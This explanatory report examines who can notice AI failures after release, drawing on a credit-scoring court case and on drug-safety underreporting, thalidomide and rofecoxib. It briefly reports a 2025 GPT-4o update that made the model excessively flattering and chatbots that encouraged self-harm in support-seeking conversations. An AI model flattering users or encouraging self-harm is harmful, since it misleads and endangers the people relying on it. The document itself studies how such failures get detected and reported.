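# Who Is Positioned to Notice AI Failures: Developers, Deployers or Affected People

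## What has to happen before a failure is noticed

AI systems now score credit applicants, answer medical questions and carry out tasks on people's computers, and some fail after release in ways that testing did not predict. The company that built the system, the organisation that uses it and the people it affects can each report these failures, but they have different evidence, so a failure that is obvious to one may be invisible to the others. A legal duty to report failures has no effect until someone notices one.

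An Austrian dispute over a phone contract shows how evidence of a failure is divided among the parties. A mobile operator refused a customer, known in court as CK, a €10-a-month contract because her credit standing was too low. The operator relied on an automated score from a credit assessment firm, now named Dun & Bradstreet Austria. Advocate General Richard de la Tour (2024) set out the facts for the EU's Court of Justice in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*.

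CK knew she had been refused and why. She presumably knew her own finances, but not which of her data had gone into the score, or how. When she asked, the little information the firm gave her suggested a particularly high rating, although it had actually profiled her as unable to pay even €10 a month. The operator had her request and the score, but because it turned her away, it would never learn whether she would have paid. Only the firm had the formula, the data behind her rating and the profiles of other people scored under the same rule.

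The Viennese court that heard CK's case saw a plain contradiction between the two ratings. It did not find that the refusal was wrong, and she had no way to show that it was. The court's expert thought checking the firm's account would require at least 25 comparable profiles from the same period. But those profiles contain other people's personal data, and Austrian case law treats a scoring algorithm as a trade secret.

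An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that the firm had infringed CK's right to an explanation. More than five years later, the Court of Justice was still deciding what that right includes. According to its press release on the judgment, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the firm must explain which data it used and how, in terms the customer can follow, and handing over an algorithm is not enough. If the firm objects that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or infringe other people's privacy, it must give the disputed information to a court or regulator, which then decides how much the customer may see.

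Not all automated scoring uses AI, but an applicant rejected by an AI model would face the same division of evidence. The EU's AI Act classes AI that evaluates people's creditworthiness as high-risk, but according to Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026), the rules for such stand-alone systems don't start until 2 December 2027.

### The three parties

A developer is an organisation that trains or builds an AI model or system. The EU AI Act's *Article 3* uses the word "provider", and extends it to anyone who has a system built and markets it under their own name. A deployer is an organisation, such as a hospital, bank or employer, that uses the system in its own work or service. Someone at home who asks a chatbot about a rash is not a deployer, because the Act excludes personal, non-professional use.

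That person is an affected person, a term that covers anyone on whom the system acts. The Act mentions "affected persons" but gives them no entry in its list of definitions, although the EU AI Act's *Recital 13* accepts that a system may affect people other than its deployer. What they can see varies a great deal:

- Users deal with the system directly and see its outputs, at least the ones addressed to them.
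- Subjects of decisions, like CK, see a result. It may be no more than a letter, and they may not know that a machine had any part in it.
- Third parties have no relation to the system at all. A pedestrian whom a self-driving car hits will know at once what happened. A woman whose face someone has put into a fake video may never come across it.

Organisations can be affected too, for instance a supplier that a purchasing model keeps ranking last.

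One organisation can fill several of these roles. Under Recital 83 of the EU AI Act, an operator that acts in more than one role at once must meet the obligations of each. A bank that trains its own scoring model is both developer and deployer, and holds both sets of evidence if its departments share what they know. Dun & Bradstreet kept the formula secret and also ran the scoring, which left the phone operator with little more than the result.

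Several organisations are often involved in a single AI system. For example, a developer may license a model to a software company, which builds it into a product that a hospital buys. Signs of trouble are then spread across all three. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, conclude that no single actor can see every potential indicator of harm, and that some diffuse harms are discovered only if the people affected speak up.

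### Failures, incidents and near misses

A failure is behaviour that departs from what the system was meant to do or should do, whether or not harm follows. An incident is a failure that caused harm, and a near miss is one that could have but didn't. Suppose a scoring model misreads a postcode. If the applicant is denied a loan as a result, that is an incident. If a clerk spots the error before the decision letter goes out, it is a near miss. If the misreading shifts the score by a single point, too little to have changed any decision, it is a failure but neither an incident nor a near miss.

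Not everyone uses these definitions. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) explains that the OECD, an intergovernmental body, has a separate term, "AI hazard", for events that could plausibly lead to an incident. Legal definitions mostly start from harm that has already happened.

A near miss has no victim to complain, so the only people who know about it are whoever caught the error or whoever keeps the transcript, the stored record of the model's inputs and outputs. Other high-risk industries collect near misses systematically, but Sidhu and colleagues found that AI has no widely adopted equivalent.

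### From a sign to a pattern

Before anyone knows of a failure, someone has to see a sign of it, suspect that something is wrong, trace the problem to the AI system and report it to somebody who can act. Someone then has to compare that report with others to find out whether the failure was a one-off.

*The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes* (Felstiner, Abel and Sarat, 1980) describes a similar path for legal disputes. A person perceives an injury (naming), holds someone responsible for it (blaming) and asks for a remedy (claiming). For example, shipyard workers with asbestosis for years took it for granted that a decade of installing insulation would leave them short of breath. Although they had the symptom every day, they had no complaint to make until they came to see it as a problem. According to the paper, most potential disputes end at these early stages, well before they could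 reach a court.

They also pointed out that the early losses are hard to study. To find out who has failed to notice an illness, a researcher has to ask about symptoms, and asking can change what people notice. Public surveys about AI failures have the same problem.

Noticing a failure also requires attribution, which means tracing a harm to the system that caused it. A refused applicant may instead blame a clerk, a typing error or an old unpaid bill. Even a party that knows the AI is at fault may not know why. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. Users could see the flattery but not the changes to training that might explain it. Even OpenAI, which had access to those changes, could offer only the hypothesis that several changes which looked beneficial individually had combined to cause the problem. Ezell and colleagues argue that explaining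 incidents with AI agents, systems that act on their own through software tools, requires activity logs, system documentation and details of those tools. Public incident databases usually lack such sensitive material, including the chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes out before it acts.

Reporting a failure is often difficult. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a study of channels for reporting AI flaws, found that even experienced AI researchers struggle to work out where to send a report. Developers often keep two or three separate email addresses for different kinds of report. In other industries, according to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), mandatory reporting typically applies to businesses, while reporting by users and the public is voluntary. The people who see a harm most directly therefore usually have no duty to report it.

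Comparison is the last step, and the one affected people are least able to carry out. Someone refused credit cannot tell from that one refusal whether the model marks down their whole district. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical credit model in a non-English-speaking country that penalises residents of certain postcodes. In this scenario, no one has the money to pursue the problem, no journalist writes about it, and the lender eventually replaces the system without anyone having identified the pattern.

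### The chance that a failure becomes known

Each step works only on what the step before let through, so the probabilities multiply. If we fold suspicion and attribution into one factor, the chance that a failure leads to a report is

P(report) = P(sign) × P(AI suspected | sign) × P(report made | sign and AI suspected)

where the vertical bar means "given". Take some invented numbers. Half of all failures produce a sign that somebody can see, 40% of those lead that person to suspect the AI, and 30% of the suspicions end in a report:

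0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.06

Out of 1,000 failures, 500 are visible, 200 lead someone to suspect the AI, and 60 are reported. Someone who sees only the reports can't distinguish the other 940 from cases where the system worked.

A better reporting form can capture only the failures that people already suspect. If every suspicion led to a report, the total would rise from 60 to 200. But if people suspected the AI in only 1% of visible cases, the original form would yield between one and two reports per 1,000 failures, and a perfect form would yield five. Also making every failure visible would bring the total to ten. The share of failures reported can't exceed the success rate of the weakest step, so improving a step that already works achieves little while another step almost always fails. Felstiner and colleagues had the same worry about legal aid and small claims courts, because such reforms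 ease the late stages of a dispute and may mostly benefit people who had already got that far.

Averages can also mislead, because conspicuous failures are more likely to get through every step. For example, 1,000 conspicuous failures with chances of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 at the three steps would yield an average of 432 reports, while 1,000 quiet ones with chances of 0.1, 0.05 and 0.1 would yield half a report. Anyone who judged the system by its reports would conclude that it hardly ever fails quietly. Mengesha and colleagues make this point about public incident databases, where biases at successive filters "compound multiplicatively" in favour of sudden, dramatic harm to vocal, well-resourced, English-speaking victims.

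Parties can trace more failures when they pass evidence to each other. Suppose an applicant notices 90% of wrongful refusals but can trace only 5% of those to the model. Alone, the applicant traces 4.5% of failures. The developer can trace 90% of the failures it hears of but notices only 2% unaided, so alone it traces 1.8%. If one complaint in ten reaches the developer, and the developer checks each one against the model, together they trace 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.9, or about 8%. If every complaint reached the developer, they would trace 81%. These figures are invented, like the earlier ones, but they show why forwarding complaints can matter more than either party's own vigilance.

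A count of reports is a poor measure of danger because it depends on more than the failure rate. The expected number of reports is the number of uses, times the failure rate, times the chance that a failure is reported. If a system makes a million decisions, fails once per thousand, and 6% of failures are reported, we would expect 60 reports. If a newspaper story then doubles the chance that a failure is reported, we would expect 120 from the next million decisions, even though the failure rate is the same.

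### Waiting for reports and going to look

A spontaneous report is one that someone sends in unprompted after suspecting a problem, and it has to pass every step above. Active surveillance is a deliberate search of records or outcomes, whether or not anyone has complained. The 25 profiles that the Viennese expert wanted would have been a small example of it. NIST, the US standards institute, describes monitoring after deployment as ranging from incident monitoring to field studies.

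The two methods can produce vastly different counts. Mengesha and colleagues asked how many conversations in the United States involved a chatbot that encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them, when a user sought support. One large database built from news reports held two matching cases for 2024. The researchers estimated that there were about 2.4 million such conversations that year and 4 million in 2025. They based the estimate on OpenAI's published figure that about 0.15% of its users active in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and on OpenAI's grading of its models' replies.

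The two numbers are not directly comparable, because both database entries were deaths, while the estimate counts conversations, most of which may have ended without injury. The estimate also depends on other companies' chatbots and users resembling OpenAI's. Even if the estimate is much too high, no volume of news reports would have revealed the scale, because that required searching conversations that only the developer held.

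Active surveillance also misses failures, because it finds only what somebody chose to look for. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which humans reported 38.3% of production incidents and automated monitors caught the rest. *FLARE-AI* likewise holds that developers and deployers cannot find every critical flaw, particularly when people use a system in settings its makers never considered.

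Medicine has used both methods for decades, which makes drugs and medical devices useful comparisons. They reach the public after limited testing, and there are long records of whether the manufacturer, the doctor or hospital, or the patient noticed harm after release. Researchers have also checked how many drug reactions never reached the reporting system. The comparison is weakest at attribution, because a patient usually knows about the pill, whereas a rejected applicant may not know that a model was involved. The drug figures therefore probably make AI failures look easier to attribute than they are.

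## How many drug reactions go unreported, and why

Counting reports cannot show how many are missing. To find out, researchers look for drug reactions by another route and then check which of them reached the reporting system. They might read the notes of every patient on a hospital ward for a few months, list each suspected reaction and look for those cases in the regulator's files. The underreporting rate is the share they don't find there:

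underreporting rate = 1 − (reactions reported ÷ reactions found by intensive checking)

If the ward notes contain 200 reactions and the regulator has reports of 12, the rate is 1 − 12/200, or 94%.

In *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions*, Hazell and Shakir (2006) found the same figure as the median of the results they reviewed. They looked for studies that quantified underreporting, whatever their method or setting, and found 37 from 12 countries, with 43 estimates in total. The middle half of the results (the interquartile range) ran from 82% to 98%.

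The studies only partly support the idea that doctors report serious reactions more often than mild ones. In five of the ten general practice studies, a median of 95% of all reactions went unreported, compared with 80% of the more serious or severe ones. In five of the eight hospital studies, the median for serious reactions was still 95%. Across nineteen studies of particular serious reactions to particular drugs, the median was 85%.

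These rates depend on the accuracy of the intensive checks behind them. A reviewer reading ward notes can list only the harms that look like drug reactions, so a harm that nobody connects with the drug is missing from both the reviewer's count and the count of reports. This applies above all to harms that are also common in people not taking the drug, such as heart attacks. But a regulator would learn little from another report of an upset stomach from a familiar antibiotic, so an under-reporting rate of 94% doesn't mean that 94% of the useful information is missing.

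### Why multiplying the reports doesn't work

Scaling up the number of reports gives an unreliable estimate of total reactions because the multiplier is very sensitive to the underreporting rate. For an underreporting rate *u*, the multiplier is 1/(1 − *u*), or about 17 if 6% of reactions reach the regulator. At that 94% underreporting rate, 60 reports would represent 1,000 reactions. At 82% they would represent about 330, and at 98% they would represent 3,000. Half of the results that Hazell and Shakir collected lay outside the range of 82% to 98%.

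Reporting rates vary just as widely for reactions that no doctor could overlook. Toxic epidermal necrolysis is a life-threatening reaction in which the skin comes away in sheets. According to the review *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings*, Canada had 674 episodes over six years, and only 4% reached the national monitoring programme. At one Australian centre, staff had reported the cases of 71.6% of 81 patients with severe skin reactions. Estimating the true number of cases would mean multiplying reports by 25 in Canada and by 1.4 at the Australian centre.

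Reporting also depends on factors other than how dangerous a drug is. *Analysis of the reporting of adverse drug reactions in children and adolescents*, which covers 20,854 German reports, lists several: whether the reaction is already known, how severe it is, how long the drug has been on the market, who is reporting, what the media are covering and what the law requires. It concludes that nobody can separate these influences from one another.

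Suppose an old drug and a new one each have 30 reports. If doctors report 3% of reactions to the old drug and 15% of reactions to the new one, the true totals are 1,000 and 200. A fixed multiplier would make the two drugs look equally harmful. (These numbers are invented.)

Comparisons over time have the same problem. *Patterns of Spontaneous Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Germany* attributes much of the growth in the EU's database to non-serious reports from patients and other non-professionals after a 2012 change in the law. Applying a multiplier to the report counts would make that legal change look like a rise in injuries. It would also multiply the reports of reactions that the drug didn't cause.

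### Why professionals don't report

In 1976 the British drug safety researcher W. H. W. Inman proposed a list of reasons why health professionals fail to report drug reactions, which became known as the "seven deadly sins". The list has since grown well past seven, and *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues, 2023) used it to classify the answers in 65 studies from 36 countries. The table arranges most of the paper's reasons by the step at which the report is lost.

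| Where the report is lost | Reason | Studies mentioning it (of 65) | Average share of respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not recognising | Ignorance of how to recognise a reaction, or of what to report and where | 56 | 37.8% |
| Not recognising | Complacency: only well-tolerated drugs reach the market | 30 | 28.6% |
| Doubting the cause | Diffidence: fear of looking foolish over a mere suspicion | 29 | 26.9% |
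| Doubting the cause | Insecurity: it is nearly impossible to be certain | 22 | 34.4% |
| Not bothering | Lethargy: no time, no interest, forgetting | 55 | 33.3% |
| Not bothering | No reporting form to hand | 22 | 37.4% |
| Not bothering | Indifference: one case adds nothing | 18 | 23.5% |
| Not bothering | No payment for reporting | 14 | 22.2% |
| Not bothering | Reporting is somebody else's job | 12 | 20.9% |
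| Fearing consequences | Lawsuits | 19 | 19.5% |
| Fearing consequences | Harm to the patient or to professional relationships | 7 | 24.5% |
| Fearing consequences | Breach of confidentiality | 6 | 13.4% |

Ignorance belongs in two places, because some doctors don't recognise a reaction and others recognise it but don't know where to send the form.

The table shows how often researchers heard each reason, not how many reports it prevented. Surveys are also a poor way to study the first step, recognising a reaction, because doctors can say they were too busy to report but can't list the reactions they missed. The surveys therefore probably understate how often reactions go unrecognised. Felstiner and colleagues had the same difficulty studying legal grievances that people never noticed. In addition, none of the 65 studies described the people who didn't answer.

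In a Dutch project described in *Medical students as adverse drug event managers*, students interviewed patients, identified and reported drug reactions, and then asked the attending physicians why they had not reported them. The physicians agreed that all the reactions were worth reporting. They gave 146 reasons in total, covering 56 of the 65 cases. About half were excuses such as lack of time. Another 33 reflected indifference, meaning the physician saw little point in reporting. Difficulty in judging the cause came up only 6 times, fear of looking foolish 5 times, and fear of litigation never.

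Doctors elsewhere describe different obstacles. For *Adverse drug reaction reporting practice and associated factors among medical doctors* (2020), Nadew, Beyene and Beza surveyed 407 doctors at government hospitals in Addis Ababa. They found that 95.3% agreed that reporting is a professional duty, but 93.6% thought they had to be sure of a reaction before reporting it, and 51.4% believed that fear of legal liability discouraged reporting. In Uganda, Kiguba, Karamagi and colleagues found in *Recognition and reporting of suspected adverse drug reactions by surveyed healthcare professionals* (2014) that 64% of respondents would report only if they were sure the drug was responsible, and about 45% did not know what happened to the information on the form.

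Doctors who wait for certainty before reporting a reaction defeat the purpose of the reporting system. A doctor can seldom prove from one patient that a drug caused a symptom. Any proof comes from comparing many uncertain reports, so withholding one reduces the evidence available.

These attitudes seem to have changed little over the years. García-Abeijon and colleagues found much the same ones when they reviewed the question in 2009, although fear of legal trouble came up in 29 of 45 studies then and in 19 of 65 in the update. The earlier studies were mostly European and the later ones mostly Asian and African, so this drop may be due more to geography than to time.

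### What raises the number of reports

*Improving adverse drug event reporting by healthcare professionals* (Shalviri, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2024), a systematic review published by the medical evidence organisation Cochrane, examined attempts to get professionals to report more. It found 15 usable studies with about 62,000 participants, all in high-income countries.

The best-supported way to increase reporting is to give professionals an education session, a reminder card and a reporting form. Those who received all three sent in three times as many reports as those who carried on as usual (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 5.9, five studies). Reports of unexpected reactions rose 4.7-fold and reports about new drugs rose 8.7-fold, though the second figure comes from only two studies. Regulators need these two kinds of report most. In a single study, adding questions about drug reactions to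 a hospital discharge form roughly doubled reports.

Shalviri and colleagues rate all of this as low-certainty evidence. They could not tell whether letters and emails, links in electronic patient records, or packages that include financial incentives had any effect. None of the 15 studies counted false reports, so nobody knows how much of the increase came from them. The gains may not last. García-Abeijon and colleagues cite trials in which the effect of training wore off, and they recommend repeating the training.

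If 6% of drug reactions reach the regulator, tripling that share through training would raise it to 18% and leave 82% unreported.

### Patients as reporters

Britain set up its reporting system, the Yellow Card Scheme, in 1964 after the thalidomide disaster. At first only doctors could use it, and pharmacists and nurses joined much later. In 1983 a working party rejected the idea of letting patients report directly and advised them to tell their doctors instead, hoping the doctors would pass the information on. Patients gained access in October 2005.

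Avery, Anderson and colleagues (2011), in *Evaluation of patient reporting of adverse drug reactions*, compared the two groups over the next two years.

| Yellow Card reports, October 2005 to September 2007 | Patients | Professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Number of reports | 5,180 | 20,949 |
| Median number of suspected reactions per report | 3 | 2 |
| Median words describing the reaction | 45 | 15 |
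| Contained a reaction the regulator classes as serious | 58.3% | 58.8% |
| Recorded a hospital stay | 12.9% | 18.8% |
| Recorded a threat to life | 6.2% | 11.1% |
| Median days from reaction to report | 104 | 28 |

Patients' reports added to what their doctors had reported. Together, the two groups named about 41,000 different pairings of a drug with a reaction, and only 10.6% of these came from both.

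Avery and colleagues also tested whether patients' reports helped to find new risks. Regulators look for a reaction that makes up a larger share of one drug's reports than of other drugs' reports, and treat it as a signal to investigate. Adding the patients' reports to the professionals' produced 508 signals that neither set had produced alone, but removed 186 that the professionals' reports had produced by themselves. Signals can disappear because the test compares shares. If 10 of 100 reports on a drug mention dizziness, and another 100 arrive that don't, the share falls from 10% to 5% and may no longer stand out.

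On balance, patients' reports added more signals than they obscured. The combined data contained 47 signals for serious reactions that were missing from the official product information, compared with eight that disappeared. A signal is only a reason to investigate, and the study did not check how many of these were real. Patients' reports alone were a weaker source than professionals' reports. They produced a signal for 3.9% of their drug-reaction pairings, compared with 6.7% for professionals, and fewer of the patients' signals concerned serious reactions.

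Patients described the experience of a reaction better than professionals did. In a closer reading of 230 patient reports and 179 professional ones, 47% of the patients wrote about the effect on their lives, compared with 12% of the professionals. Some patients described panic, suicidal thoughts or sensations like electric shocks. As evidence of cause, 61% of patients noted that the reaction had followed taking the drug, 26% that it had eased when they stopped, and 7% that it came back when they started again. A reaction that stops and returns with the drug is about the strongest evidence of cause that a single case can provide.

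The weak points were delay and medical background. Patients took a median of 104 days to report, but more than 60% of their reports lacked the dates needed to calculate this. The best evidence on medical background comes from a Dutch study, *The Quality of Clinical Information in Adverse Drug Reaction Reports* (Rolfes, van Hunsel and colleagues, 2017), which found 197 cases that both the patient and the patient's own health professional had reported independently. Assessors scored each report for relevant clinical detail without knowing who had written it.

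The patient's and the professional's reports fell into the same quality band in 54.3% of cases, and less often when the reaction was serious. The professional's report was better in 52 cases and the patient's in 38. Patients were less likely than professionals to mention the patient's other medicines (63.5% against 75%). Where a test result mattered, 25% of patients' reports included one, compared with 39% of professionals'.

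In one pair of reports, the patient gave more detail than the health professional, contrary to the averages. A 71-year-old woman lost her senses of taste and smell a month after starting a blood pressure drug. She wrote that eating felt like chewing paper, that she had lost weight and that she had used her other medicine for years without trouble. The professional wrote that there were no other possible causes, but left out her other medicines and her medical history. Such pairs exist only when both the patient and the professional think a reaction worth reporting, so they are not a random sample and can't show how well the average patient would report one.

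Most patients don't report anything either. In a 2009 survey of 2,028 British adults for the Yellow Card evaluation, 8.5% had heard of the scheme. Almost half of the patients who did report had learned of it at a pharmacy. Some of them had met professionals who did not know that patients could report, or who dismissed them for trying.

### Patients who noticed and were not believed

How badly that can go was the subject of the Independent Medicines and Medical Devices Safety Review's *First Do No Harm* (2020), which people usually call the Cumberlege review after its chair, Baroness Cumberlege. The UK government commissioned it after long campaigns by patients about three treatments:

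- Hormone pregnancy tests such as Primodos, which left the market in the late 1970s and which may have caused miscarriages and birth defects.
- Sodium valproate, an effective epilepsy drug that can harm the child if the mother takes it during pregnancy.
- Pelvic mesh, an implant for incontinence and prolapse that left some women in severe and lasting pain.

The Cumberlege review team met more than 700 people, mostly women. The review concludes of patients whose treatment has gone wrong that "all too often they are the first to know." Many had then told a doctor. Doctors told women with mesh that the pain was in their heads, or that it was their time of life. The barrister Michael Mansfield, who questions expert witnesses for a living, went with his partner to one such appointment. He was so taken aback by the consultant's dismissal that he did not object until they were back in the car.

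Some doctors were arrogant, but others had no way of recognising the problem. A retired GP told the review that very few GPs would know a piece of mesh if they saw one. Parents of children harmed by valproate said they had to teach their GPs about the condition before they could get a diagnosis. Some women had never known they had mesh inside them, so they could not attribute their symptoms to it.

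The Cumberlege review describes "gross under-reporting" to the Yellow Card Scheme, even though patients by then made more reports than any other group. It also blames Britain's lack of active surveillance that could have picked up the harm. The country's register of pregnancies in women with epilepsy was voluntary and captured 30% of them at best. It followed the babies for three months, which is long enough to see a cleft palate but far too short to see autism or delayed development. According to research the review cites, valproate causes physical birth defects in about 10% of children exposed in the womb, while about 40% have delayed development or autism, so the register could not detect the more common harm.

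The people who came forward already believed that a treatment had harmed them or their children, so their accounts can't show how often such beliefs are correct. The review states clearly that mesh and valproate caused physical harm, but it claims only avoidable psychological harm for all three treatments together. The accounts do establish that a harm can be obvious to many patients for years, and that they can report it to the person they are supposed to tell without anything being done. The chain of probabilities in the previous section ended with a report, so it needs another factor, the chance that whoever receives the report takes it seriously.

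On the review's recommendation, England created a Patient Safety Commissioner to press the health system to listen to patients. *PSC Impact* (2025), the office's account of its own work, credits the first commissioner, Henrietta Hughes, with many such changes.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

Drug reporting developed around a trained intermediary, a doctor or pharmacist who has seen other patients on the same drug and knows roughly what it can do. Someone who asks a chatbot about a tax return at home has no such intermediary, and a rejected loan applicant deals with a clerk who may know no more about the model than the applicant does. Hospitals that use diagnostic software are closer to the drug case. If professionals with training, a form and an acknowledged duty to report still leave most reactions unreported, there is little reason to expect more from people who have none of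 these. One advantage of having no intermediary is that nobody can dismiss a user's complaint before it reaches the developer.

AI failures are harder to attribute than drug reactions, even when people know an AI system was involved. A chatbot user may know the brand but not which version answered, or that the developer changed it last week. Pelvic mesh is a closer parallel than pills, because the Cumberlege review found that people reporting a faulty implant may not know which device they have.

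People affected by AI mostly can't use the stop-and-restart test either. A patient can stop taking a tablet for a week and see whether the rash fades. CK, the Austrian customer who was refused a phone contract, could not switch off the scoring formula to see what the operator would have done without it. A chatbot user can repeat a question, but the answers vary between attempts, so a good second answer doesn't prove that the first was a fluke.

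AI has an advantage over drugs in the records it can leave. A tablet leaves no log of what it did in the body, so researchers have to reconstruct events from notes that others wrote for another purpose. An AI system may leave a transcript that contains the failure itself. Where transcripts exist, intensive checking could be far cheaper than it is for drugs and could cover far more cases. But a transcript covers only the conversation, so it may show that a chatbot recommended a dangerous dose without showing whether anybody took it. The developer or deployer also decides how long to keep the transcript and who may read it.

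Medicine also has a system for collecting reports, and regulators who analyse them. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* proposes creating an adverse event reporting system for AI, open to both developers and downstream users. Existing public databases of AI incidents are not a substitute. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) examined 1,331 incidents involving children from three of these databases. All had come through a third party, such as a journalist, litigant, regulator or platform, and none contained a child's own account. By contrast, patients wrote a fifth of Yellow Card reports in the first two years they were allowed to submit them. The databases also tend to miss slow harm because two of the main ones define an incident as a single event, according to *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025).

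As of December 2026, there is no underreporting rate for AI comparable to the drug figures. Mengesha and colleagues treat incident databases only as a reasonable lower bound for most forms of harm. Their comparison of chatbot conversations with database entries, described earlier, does not yield an underreporting rate. Applying the 94% from medicine to AI would repeat the mistake of using a fixed multiplier, and across settings that differ even more.

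A hospital, for example, could measure an actual underreporting rate for an AI tool its doctors use. It might draw 10,000 transcripts, have clinicians read them alongside the patients' records, and find, say, 50 failures that caused harm. If 2 of those 50 had reached the hospital's incident system, the underreporting rate would be 96%. That rate would apply only to that tool, in that hospital, for the kinds of harm the clinicians could recognise.

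## Failures that show only in large numbers

A clinician rereading transcripts can count only the failures that are visible in them. Other failures look like ordinary bad luck in each case, and the only evidence of them is that the bad luck has become more common. Whether a single observer can notice such a harm depends heavily on its background rate, which is how often it occurs without the drug, device or AI system. Thalidomide and rofecoxib, two drugs that injured people on a large scale, caused harms with very different background rates.

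### Thalidomide and a defect almost nobody had seen

The German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling thalidomide in 1957 as a sedative, and doctors also prescribed it for morning sickness. Taken early in pregnancy, it could leave a child with missing or severely shortened limbs. It caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 children between 1957 and 1962, according to *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis*.

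Clinicians linked thalidomide to birth defects from a handful of cases. In Sydney, the obstetrician William McBride and the midwife Pat Sparrow made the connection after seeing several affected babies. McBride got their hospital to stop prescribing the drug in June 1961, according to Understanding Animal Research's *Sixty years on*. In Hamburg, the paediatrician Widukind Lenz first suspected the drug on 11 November 1961 and felt sure enough to phone Grünenthal by 16 November. Lenz gave these dates in a 1992 lecture, excerpted in Whonamedit's *Widukind Lenz*. The drug left the West German market ten days later, largely because of press reports, in Lenz's view.

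In a letter to *The Lancet* of 16 December 1961, McBride reported multiple severe abnormalities in almost 20% of babies whose mothers had taken thalidomide (reproduced in UNSW Embryology, *William McBride*, 2016). He ended by asking whether other readers had seen the same.

Jan Vandenbroucke explains in *Thalidomide an unanticipated adverse effect* (James Lind Library) that doctors could link the defect to thalidomide because it was visually striking, almost unheard of and closely tied to use of the drug. In *Die Thalidomid-Embryopathie*, Lenz and Knapp (1962) put the share of affected newborns in Hamburg at about 1 in 590 (0.17%), at a time when other malformations had not become more common. A doctor who saw three such babies in a few months could suspect that something had changed without using statistics.

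Even so, McBride didn't become suspicious until about four and a half years after the first affected child was born, on Christmas Day 1956. Mothers had taken thalidomide months before giving birth. Some didn't remember taking it, and others had taken it unknowingly in a flu remedy called Grippex. Lenz came to suspect the drug partly because one mother had also felt tingling and weakness in her hands and feet while taking it.

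Patients and relatives can make this kind of connection too. Vandenbroucke describes a mother whose daughter developed a rare vaginal tumour. The mother suggested that the cause might be diethylstilboestrol, which doctors had prescribed for her during pregnancy two decades earlier.

### Rofecoxib and a very common illness

Merck sold the painkiller rofecoxib as Vioxx from May 1999 to September 2004. Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues (2026) report in *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* that more than 80 million people took it. The drug raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes, which are common in older people with arthritis even if they don't take it. Brownstein, Sordo and colleagues (2007) judged in *The Tell-Tale Heart* that a clinician in those years would have been very unlikely to connect a heart attack with the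 drug.

The evidence that ended sales came from APPROVe, a trial that randomly assigned 2,586 patients to rofecoxib or a placebo to test whether the drug prevents bowel polyps. *Cardiovascular events associated with rofecoxib in a colorectal adenoma chemoprevention trial* (Bresalier, Sandler and colleagues, 2005) reports that 46 patients on rofecoxib and 26 on placebo had heart attacks, strokes or similar events. That was 1.50 events per 100 patient-years against 0.78, a relative risk of 1.92. The difference became apparent only after 18 months of treatment.

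A doctor with 100 such patients would expect about 0.8 events a year without the drug and 1.5 with it, and could not tell those apart. Yet the harm was not rare. Rofecoxib added roughly one event a year for every 140 people in the trial who took it, whereas thalidomide affected about one Hamburg newborn in 590. (That second figure covers all newborns, not just those whose mothers took the drug.)

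An earlier trial had pointed to the problem. VIGOR, reported in 2000, followed 8,076 patients with rheumatoid arthritis for a median of nine months, according to *Cardiovascular safety of rofecoxib (Vioxx)*. About 0.5% of those on rofecoxib had heart attacks, compared with 0.1% of those on naproxen, an older painkiller. That was only about 20 people compared with 4, and the trial had no placebo group. The gap might have been chance, rofecoxib might have been causing heart attacks, or naproxen might have been preventing them, as many people at first believed.

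Testing that explanation properly required a large database. *Risk of acute myocardial infarction and sudden cardiac death* (2005) used records from Kaiser Permanente, a Californian health care organisation, covering 2.3 million person-years and 8,143 cases of serious heart disease. Naproxen gave no protection against serious heart disease. The odds of it were 59% higher on rofecoxib than on celecoxib, a similar drug, and more than three times as high at large doses of rofecoxib.

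Researchers have since used old health records to see how early anyone could have spotted the risk. Patadia, Schuemie and colleagues (2018), in *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?*, found a strong association by the third quarter of 2000 in pooled records from a European network covering 30 million people. In British GP records, Moslemzadeh and colleagues found that the risk showed two years after launch when they compared each patient's months just before a heart attack, stroke or heart failure with the same patient's earlier months, and three years after launch when they compared patients with matched controls.

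In the matched comparison, the estimated increase in risk after two years was 48%, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a 5% decrease to a 132% increase. After three years the estimate was almost the same, at 46%, but the additional cases had narrowed the interval to between 18% and 81%, which made chance an unlikely explanation.

All these researchers knew in hindsight which drug and which illness to check. Patadia and colleagues found heart attacks 4.5 times as common during rofecoxib use as otherwise, well above the trial's figure of 1.92. They acknowledge that their method did not correct for other differences between users and non-users, so some of the increase they found is probably due to bias.

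Brownstein and colleagues counted heart attack admissions at two Boston hospitals, without knowing which patients had taken rofecoxib. Admissions were 18.5% higher while the drug was on sale, and a standard industrial alarm method would have flagged a rise in January 2000, eight months after launch. But the increase seems too large for the drug to explain. Americans filled about 52 million prescriptions for rofecoxib and celecoxib together in 2001. If each prescription lasted a month, about 4 million people were taking one of the drugs at any time, less than 2% of the population. Even if the drugs had doubled the risk for all of them, and allowing for their age, it is hard to account for an 18.5% rise.

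### What it means to have seen no failures

A doctor or deployer who has never seen a particular failure may take that as evidence of safety. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, give surgeons a simple check, usually called the rule of three. If an event has not occurred in *n* cases, and *n* is more than 30, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3/*n*.

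The rule follows from the chance of a clean record. If each case carries a risk *p*, the chance of no events in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)^*n*. We look for the largest risk that would still leave a 5% chance of seeing nothing:

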